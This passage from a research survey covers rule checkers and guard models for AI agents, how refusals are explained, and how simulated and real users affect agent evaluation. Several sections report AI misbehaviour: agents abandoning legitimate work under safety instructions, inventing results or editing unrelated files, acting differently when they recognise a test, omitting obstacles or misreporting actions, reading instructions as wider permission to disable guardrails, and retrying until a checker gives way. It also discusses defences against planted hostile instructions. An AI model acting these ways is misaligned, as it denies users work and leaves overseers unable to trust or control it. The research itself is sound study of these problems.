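*Reason Less, Verify More* did not separate the effect of blocking an action from the effect of explaining why. *LEANGUARD*, published in November 2026, separates them by testing two versions of the same checker. One version only refuses the call, while the other also gives the rules that the call failed, the supporting evidence and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

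Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, covering airlines, retail and telecom. Each model ran every task once without a checker and once with each version of the checker.

### Permits, requirements, prohibitions and the record of events

LeanGuard's policies can contain three kinds of rule. A permit makes an action possible at all, and the checker refuses anything without one. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold. A prohibition blocks an action even when it has a permit and meets every requirement. A call runs only if

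(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error)

At the invented travel desk, refunds would have a permit because issuing them is part of the job. The permit might require that the ticket belong to the customer, that the customer bought it within the last 24 hours, and that the customer has confirmed the refund. The Friday ticket was bought nine days ago, so the refund fails even if it meets the other two requirements.

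Because of the last condition in the formula, LeanGuard refuses a call when data is missing or unreadable, whereas a crashed gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets the call through. LeanGuard's approach can turn software faults into wrong refusals. Of the 1,702 calls it blocked on τ²-bench, 72 were blocked because of a fault in how the connecting software handled prices.

The checker keeps a record of earlier events, so a rule can require that something happened at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since an earlier event. For example, an agent must read an order's status before changing that order, and reading a different order doesn't count. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works only once. The checker also records an approved call before running it, so the agent can't repeat a one-time action while the outcome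 of the first attempt is unknown.

The 45 rules for the three desks are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the researchers proved that the checker's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof can't show that the rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules from the policy text, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

### Task success in the three versions

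| Model | No checker | Bare refusal | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Refusals without explanations lowered overall success by 3.8 points, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). With explanations, the drop was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

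The effect of the explanation itself is the difference between 68.9% and 70.9%, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time. The experiment doesn't establish that explaining a refusal raises task success.

Four of the five models did better with explanations than with bare refusals. The largest model did worse, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the explanations. It solved 43 tasks only in the version with bare refusals. In 35 of these, the checker refused nothing during the run in the version with explanations, so the model never saw an explanation. Each task ran only once per version, and the conversations with the simulated customer often diverged before the checker did anything.

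The checker also had little room to improve results here. Without it, forbidden calls changed the database in at least 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%. The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had given their approval. But the checker could spoil any run by blocking a useful call.

Nearly all the lost tasks were in retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 65.3% with bare refusals and 66.0% with explained ones. One retail rule, which limits how often an agent can modify an order, is stricter than τ²-bench's policy, and 158 blocked calls broke it. Explaining a rule doesn't help the agent if the rule blocks the correct solution.

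### What agents did after a refusal

Explanations had a clearer effect on what agents did next.

| | Bare refusal | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | 30% | 22% |

An action counts as completed properly if the agent met the missing requirement and the call then ran. The increase from 5.5% to 9.1% is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Agents also repeated refused calls less often, except for the smallest model, which repeated them after 22% of refusals in both versions. It may have been copying from its transcript, as Gumaan's small models did, but the experiment didn't test for this.

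About three quarters of the refused actions that agents later completed were in runs that solved the task, whether or not the refusals came with explanations. Agents solved the task in only about 35% of the runs that had a refusal but no such recovery. Task difficulty probably explains some of that gap, since an agent that can fix a refused call is also more likely to complete the rest of the task.

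Extra recoveries can explain at most about a third of the difference in success. The number of solved runs that included a recovery rose from 25 to 35, while the total number of solved tasks rose by about 28.

More than 90% of refused actions were never completed in either version, but many of them had no reason to go through. The researchers sorted the 1,613 policy-rule refusals by what the agent needed. The last column adds a suitable response.

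| What was needed | Refusals | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the agent is allowed to use | 534 | Switch tools, or ask the customer to act |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | Complete the step, then try again |
| Different details in the call | 252 | Correct the details |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | Move on |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask the customer |
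| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 | Explain this to the customer |

Most of the 534 refusals in the top row happened when telecom agents tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. Only 483 refusals (30%) could be resolved by completing an earlier step or getting an approval and then repeating the same call. In another 344 cases (21%), the agent should have abandoned that action. The share of actions eventually completed is therefore a poor measure of how well agents respond to refusals.

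### Letting the checker find a permitted call

When only the details of a call are wrong, the checker may be able to correct them itself. LeanGuard's repair tool tries up to 32 variations of the call in order of preference. It returns the first one it can prove the policy allows, provided the change also meets a condition meant to preserve what the customer wants. For example, if 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget have been spent, the tool could reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40, as long as the task allows a smaller amount.

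The tool found a permitted call for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong details, usually in about two milliseconds. It succeeded for 64 of 65 refused returns, each time by sending the refund to the original payment method. It also repaired 18 of 52 flight changes by charging a card instead of a travel certificate. It was much less useful where the correct value was harder to guess, repairing only 4 of 58 requests to pay a phone bill.

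The researchers ran the tool on recordings of finished runs, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it solved the task in 16 of these. It solved the task in only 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often correct, but it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have solved if they had received the repairs.

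A permitted call may not be what the customer wants. Charging a card instead of using a certificate costs the customer money, so the agent should still ask before making the change.

### Explanations written by another model

LeanGuard can give a precise reason for a refusal because it checks fixed rules. Some other designs use a language model to judge each proposed action and pass its assessment back to the agent. Their developers tested them mainly against attacks, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page or tool result, and generally found that far fewer succeeded. The tests also measured how much of the user's legitimate task the agent still completed.

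*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping the whole run after a suspicious action with giving the agent the guard model's assessment and letting it continue. The table shows how often agents completed the user's task on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, when tool results contained hostile instructions.

| Agent and benchmark | No guard | Stop the run | Return the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
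| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o, ASB | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Returning the assessment preserved more useful work than stopping the run in every row, though the size of the difference varied widely. The version that stopped the run also used a separate filter on the agent's inputs, which may account for some of the difference.

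Mou and colleagues also varied how much they told the agent. Qwen2.5-14B completed 58.1% of its ASB tasks when it received the full assessment, which included a short analysis and a judgment about whether the action came from a hostile instruction. With only a safety rating, it completed 52.5%, almost the same as with no guard. This is further evidence that the content of a message matters, although warning an agent about a hostile instruction helps it in a different way from naming the refund rule its action violates.

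A guard trained to detect attacks may also miss ordinary rule violations. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, agents using ToolSafe's guard solved 71.6% of the tasks, about the same as without a checker. Forbidden changes still took effect in 22 runs, compared with 28 without a checker and none with LeanGuard.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard called Tri-Guard to give one of three verdicts: proceed, update or refuse. "Update" is for plans that mix a legitimate task with something unsafe. The agent then receives written feedback and revises its plan, and the guard checks the new version. If the guard hasn't approved a plan after three attempts, the run ends.

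Four agents facing two types of hostile instruction completed an average of 28.5% of the legitimate tasks without a guard and 68.6% with Tri-Guard. With Tri-Guard's base model as the guard, without the special training, they completed only about 26%, because that model rarely used its option to request a revision and led the agents to refuse more than half of the tasks.

ToolSafe's guard did even worse in this arrangement. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, it led to refusals in about 92% of cases, and the agent completed only 1% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 61% under Tri-Guard. These results look very different from those of Mou and colleagues, who used other agents and delivered the feedback differently. A guard's effect on useful work evidently depends on the system around it.

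### Explanation or second chance?

As in the revision experiments, some of the benefit may come from the extra attempt rather than the message. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this with a decision gate that combines two checks. Ordinary code compares a proposed change with the records, for instance by calculating a baggage allowance. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The gate counts an answer as "no" only when the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so an uncertain answer doesn't block the change.

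If the gate rejects a proposed call, the harness discards it, sends the agent the list of problems and asks for another call. Neither the rejected call nor the list stays in the transcript. This should make the agent less likely to copy the rejected call, although the researchers didn't measure that.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, with one run per task.

| What the gate did | Tasks solved |
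|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% |
| Sent every change back once without checking it | 50.0% |
| Used only the model's answers | 57.1% |
| Used only the code checks | 68.0% |
| Used both | 72.0% |

A second chance alone did not help GPT-4.1, and most of the improvement came from the code checks. A further test with three runs per task and a different simulated customer gave similar results. GPT-4.1 solved 26% of the tasks in all three runs without the gate, 28% when every change was sent back once, and 40% with the full gate.

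But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained just as much from having every change sent back, or from random objections, as from the full gate, with its rate rising from 32% to 42%. Some agents apparently need an explanation of what is wrong, while others mainly need a prompt to look again. In LeanGuard's comparison, agents given bare refusals could also try again, so the chance to retry does not explain its result.

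Many mistakes also break no rule. In a sample of 101 incorrect airline calls, 42 passed all of the gate's questions, because the questions covered the airline's rules but not everything the customer had asked for.

### Advice before the agent acts

Some mistakes never lead to a tool call that a checker could refuse. For example, a telecom agent may skip a troubleshooting step and tell the customer that nothing more can be done. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this by turning each τ²-bench policy into a map of required steps. After each customer message, a second model locates the conversation on the map and gives the agent the next step.

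The researchers compared this with *PolicyGuard*, which waits for the agent to propose a change and then, if necessary, blocks it and suggests a remedy. GPT-5.4 was both the agent and the checker. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all four attempts.

| Desk | No guidance | Block and suggest a remedy | Advise at every customer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
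| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

At the airline desk, blocking and advising did about equally well, and at the retail desk neither clearly helped. In telecom, early advice tripled the success rate, while blocking achieved almost nothing. More than half of the telecom policy's requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with less than 5% at the other two desks. A telecom agent may have skipped several steps by the time it proposes a change, if it proposes one at all.

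Giving the agent the whole map in advance did not work nearly as well. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 25.0% without guidance, 32.5% with the map in its prompt, and 67.5% when the second model tracked its progress. On a similar set of retail tasks, putting the map in the prompt lowered success from 57.5% to 35.0%. The agent seems to benefit from getting guidance about the next step when that step becomes relevant.

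Kang and colleagues report that the advice costs 34 to 56 cents per task and makes conversations take about five and a half times as long. Where simple code checks on proposed changes are enough, they would be much cheaper.

### Useful work lost

Written advice can also make an agent too cautious. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) condenses 461 recorded failures by coding agents into 15 sets of instructions. Each set describes when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions, and what to do instead. Under one set, for example, the agent should fix the program instead of changing a test to hide a bug, unless the user has asked for the test to be corrected. The agent reads the relevant instructions before it acts, and nothing intercepts its actions.

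Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 100 new tasks three times with the instructions and three times without. Each task combined legitimate work with a step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the instructions, the share of runs that handled everything correctly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The share with improper behavior, such as editing unrelated files or inventing results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%.

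Three reviewers then judged what the instructions had changed in each of the 300 guided runs:

| Effect | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no useful work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but with useful work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Useful work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and useful work lost | 1 |

Altogether, 129 runs became safer and 55 lost useful work. In 58 runs, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work that it could have done safely, which never happened without the instructions. In a typical failure, the agent correctly recognized the unsafe step but then dropped the rest of the task too. The reviewers agreed closely, but they could see which runs had used the instructions, and this may have influenced their judgments.

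A checker prevents far more useful work if it leaves the agent no permitted way to complete its task. In a separate test of LeanGuard on simulated business applications, the rules let agents read records but not change anything. Agents completed 53.1% of ordinary tasks without the checker and 12.5% with it, even though every refusal came with an explanation. Success fell from 66.6% to zero in the travel application but stayed at about 75% in telecom, where the tasks rarely required changes.

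### What to include in a refusal and when to stop

No experiment has varied the parts of a refusal one by one, but these results suggest what it should contain. It should tell the agent that the action did not run, which rule the action broke, and which fact in the records shows this. It should also say whether the same action could still be allowed, and under what conditions. Since agents often abandon too much of a request, the message should mention any other part that they can still complete.

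For the refund at the travel desk, a useful refusal might read: "The refund did not run. The customer bought this basic fare nine days ago, and refunds are allowed only within 24 hours of purchase. Changing the request won't make a refund possible. You can offer travel credit, and you can still book flight C."

When the missing item is the customer's approval or a choice between alternatives, the agent should ask the customer. When the policy rules the action out, the agent should drop that action, explain why, and continue with the rest of the task. If the agent has reason to think the refusal is wrong or the case deserves an exception, a person with the authority to decide should do so. An agent that keeps trying to get around the checker may eventually succeed. For example, the decision gate in *Think Before You Act* stops checking after two objections, and PolicyGuide blocks only the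 first unauthorized change after each customer message.

A low limit on attempts affects few requests. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, 93.4% of requests for an update were settled after one more revision, and only 2.5% reached the limit of three attempts. Similarly, after its second objection, the decision gate tells the agent to reply to the customer instead of trying the call again.

Agents can also hand a problem to a person too early. For telecom tasks, the decision gate therefore checks whether any required troubleshooting steps remain before the agent hands over. With the gate, all eight models tested solved more telecom tasks in all three runs, by 16.9 points on average. This gain disappeared with a different simulated customer, so it may depend heavily on how customers behave. The researchers switched the check off for airline tasks, where it had flagged 26% of handovers in otherwise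 successful runs.

In an audit of 18 PolicyGuide failures, its advice had sent the customer to a human too soon in ten cases. In the other eight, the agent had failed to transfer the customer when it should have.

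## Evidence from real users and deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, a language model or a script played the user. The decision gate's gain on telecom tasks disappeared when its developers changed the simulated customer, so results can depend on which model plays the customer. Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated customer with people. Other studies follow developers who use coding agents in their own work.

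### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the airline and retail customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then had 31 language models play the same customers.

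The table compares the people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also gave less information at a time than simulators did. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would give a full name, an email address and an order number. When a conversation went badly, people complained or accused the agent of being unreasonable, while simulators politely tried something else. The researchers identified these behaviors by matching words and patterns, a rough method, and counted reactions across whole conversations, not just after the agent's mistakes.

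To compare a simulator with people on any such measure, they used the Dice coefficient, where M is the simulator's value and H the human one:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulator scores 100 on a measure when its value is identical to the human value. For politeness, GPT-4o would score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. An overall index combines these scores with task success and the ratings that customers gave afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other reached 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

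The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators. The highest rate among the many simulators tested was 77.8%, but the typical gap was smaller. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulators that provide all their information unprompted and never show impatience. This is plausible, but the experiment replaced the whole customer rather than changing one habit at a time, so it can't show which habit matters most. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, apparently because those models followed their role instructions poorly.

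People often disagreed with the automatic check of the database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can be wrong, because it may reject a valid alternative and τ-bench has known errors. A customer can also be wrong, for example by overlooking a wrong flight in a booking that the agent reports as complete.

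These figures measure how often agents succeed, not how much a correction helps. If a cooperative simulator raises the success rate equally with and without a correction, the measured benefit of the correction stays the same. But real corrections are probably shorter and vaguer than simulated ones. In the planted-error experiment, comments that only marked an answer as wrong helped less than comments that included the fix. Benefits measured with simulated users may therefore be somewhat too high.

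### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and different speakers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the user. A GPT-4o agent's success rate on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then chose 18 tasks for people to attempt, based on five earlier runs of each task with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, the success rate was 45.2%.

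The average success rates in simulation and with people differ only slightly, but the gaps are larger for some groups of tasks. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of the first gap is probably an artifact of how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and would then look impossible. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, because chance alone should move a repeated result toward the benchmark's average of about 68%. But each level had only three tasks, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the drop.

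The agent also succeeded more often with some groups than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and could be due to chance. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not show these differences.

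### When agents recognize a test

A simulation can also make agents look less responsive than they are in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether agents heed warnings they encounter during a task. The researchers compared six models' results on a safety test with their behavior in similar situations from anonymized Codex records.

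All six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Their reasoning traces suggest why. In the test, the models wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Many then guessed wrongly what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its inputs.

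That mistake is understandable, because a genuine warning and a planted instruction can look much alike. Both are outside text that tells the agent to change what it is doing. However, the real cases matched the test cases only approximately, and the attempts with a wrong guess may have differed in other ways.

The problem of models recognizing evaluations may grow as they improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Inconsistent tool results or made-up data can reveal a simulation even when the user's messages come from real conversations.

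### How often developers step in, and why

Coding agents leave detailed records, so most evidence from real work concerns software. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's developers can discuss, revise and accept.

In 58% of these pull requests, nobody intervened. When developers intervened, they typically went through only two rounds with the agent, though some had to repeat guidance or start again with a new pull request. The run after the first intervention was 20.8 steps and 8.4 minutes shorter than the initial one. This doesn't show that the intervention made the agent more efficient, because fixing part of a change is usually a smaller job than making the whole change.

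Developers who work alongside an agent in a code editor seem to steer it more continuously. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified the whole task at the start. They refined their requests and managed the agent throughout the session. Baumann and colleagues studied another set of 6,000 sessions and found that only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. Some of the rest may have been wrong, but developers also discard working code when their plans change.

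When *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers why they interrupt agents, the three most common reasons were:

- The agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%).
- It had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
- It had changed more than the developer requested (51%).

Developers also wanted agents to pause and check in at similar points. Only one of their reasons for interrupting is purely about the goal. InterruptBench's simulated users add, revise or drop requirements, but real developers also object to how the agent is working and how much of the project it is changing. The percentages come from what developers remember doing, so they may not match how often each problem leads to an interruption.

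Laboratory studies can record what people do, but with smaller samples. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) divided recordings of developers' sessions into activities, such as following the agent's progress or backtracking to an earlier point in the conversation. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using Copilot, explains that a developer may keep the agent's progress on screen without reading it, or read code without moving the mouse. In a recording, the time before an interruption therefore isn't a reliable measure of when the developer noticed a problem. People may also supervise an agent more closely when they know someone is watching.

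It is much harder to establish whether stepping in improves the result, and developers' impressions are unreliable. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers took 19% longer with Cursor but believed it had cut their completion time by 20%. The experiment tested an earlier generation of tools and measured the effect of using AI, not of correcting it, but developers could be similarly mistaken about whether a correction saved time.

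### Messages to a running agent in current products

Companies now present the steering messages described earlier as an ordinary feature. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) states that users can steer the agent while it works without losing context.

Newer products also let the agent start the exchange. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate and otherwise waits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* explains that developers who build their own applications have to supply this question tool and display the question themselves. OpenAI's suggested instructions for GPT-6.2 tell the agent to keep working under reasonable, reversible assumptions and to state them. The agent should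 stop and ask when it is blocked, when the scope of the task changes greatly or when the user has to make a decision, and it should check in before any destructive action.

These descriptions of how the products should work include no measurements of whether users get better results. Still, an agent that asks early and does only unrelated work while it waits for an answer would avoid much of the loss that Gulati and colleagues measured for late clarifications. But it has to judge correctly which work is unrelated, and if it has misunderstood the goal, it may not know it needs to ask.

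### Obstacles that the agent doesn't report

Suppose the customer at the invented travel desk wants an exception to the refund rule and asks the agent to send the airline a medical certificate. The upload failed, so the agent finds no file. If the agent tells the customer, the customer can upload the certificate again. But if it sends the request without the certificate and replies, "I've asked the airline for an exception," the reply is true but doesn't mention the missing certificate, so the customer has no reason to correct anything.

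OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

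The improvement shows that the models can often report an obstacle when told to, so a failure to notice obstacles doesn't fully explain the omissions. The added instructions are part of Codex, so a company that uses the same models in its own harness would need to write and test similar ones. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, had also sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or had not performed, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which agents had read routine instructions as giving wider permission than anyone had meant, as described in TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

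The earlier formula for accepting corrections shows what silence costs. It included t, the share of wrong answers that users correct. A user has to see a mistake before correcting it, so t is the product of v, the share of mistakes that the user can see, and c, the share of visible mistakes that the user corrects. Leaving aside mistaken corrections, the benefit is:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)vcr

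If an agent is right 80% of the time, c is 80% and r is 90%, corrections add 14.4 percentage points when every mistake is visible. They add only 7.2 points when the agent's reports hide half of the mistakes. Making the agent better at following corrections can't make up the difference, because the hidden mistakes don't get corrected.

Users who know this may not rely on the agent's reports alone. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents valued information about the agent's tool use and intermediate states but doubted its summaries. However, reading the record of a long run takes time, and saving time is a major reason people delegate work. A program that checks whether the certificate reached the airline would catch the omission without relying on the agent's account.

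### Why corrected runs can look worse

People tend to step in when the work is already going badly. A simple comparison of corrected and uncorrected runs can therefore make useful corrections look harmful.

The table shows 200 invented runs, 100 easy and 100 hard. Users correct 20 of the easy runs and 80 of the hard ones. A correction raises the chance of success from 90% to 95% on easy runs and from 30% to 50% on hard ones.

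| | Corrected runs | Uncorrected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 succeed | 72 of 80 succeed |
| Hard | 40 of 80 succeed | 6 of 20 succeed |
| All | 59% | 78% |

The corrected runs did 19 points worse, although corrections improved the odds in every case. Without any corrections, those same 100 runs would have succeeded only 42% of the time. The observed difference is the sum of two parts:

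59 − 78 = (59 − 42) + (42 − 78) = 17 − 36

The first part, 17 points, is the real benefit of correction. The second is the selection effect, which comes from users choosing to correct the more troubled runs. Records of real work contain the 59% and the 78% but not the 42%, because nobody saw how the corrected runs would have ended without help.

Comparing runs of similar difficulty reduces this error, but the records may not show everything the user noticed before stepping in. The opposite error can occur if users abandon hopeless runs without comment and correct only those that seem worth saving, which would make corrections look more effective than they are. Sohail and colleagues found that some developers added their own code to Copilot's pull requests, so a successful result may be due more to the developer's work than to the agent's response.

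Observation is still the best way to learn what people ask for, how often they step in and which problems they miss. Measuring the benefit of feedback requires paired runs, and rebuilding real sessions as tests is one way to get them. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes SWE-Together, a benchmark that turns recorded coding sessions into tasks with checkable results and feedback based on what the users asked for. This preserves more of real users' requests than an invented script does, but each original comment responded to one agent's work, and another agent may make different mistakes.

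Zhou and colleagues recommend testing customer service agents widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers could then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. To study corrections the same way, researchers would give a random half of the participants an agent that receives their mid-task messages immediately, and the other half an agent that receives them only after it has finished.
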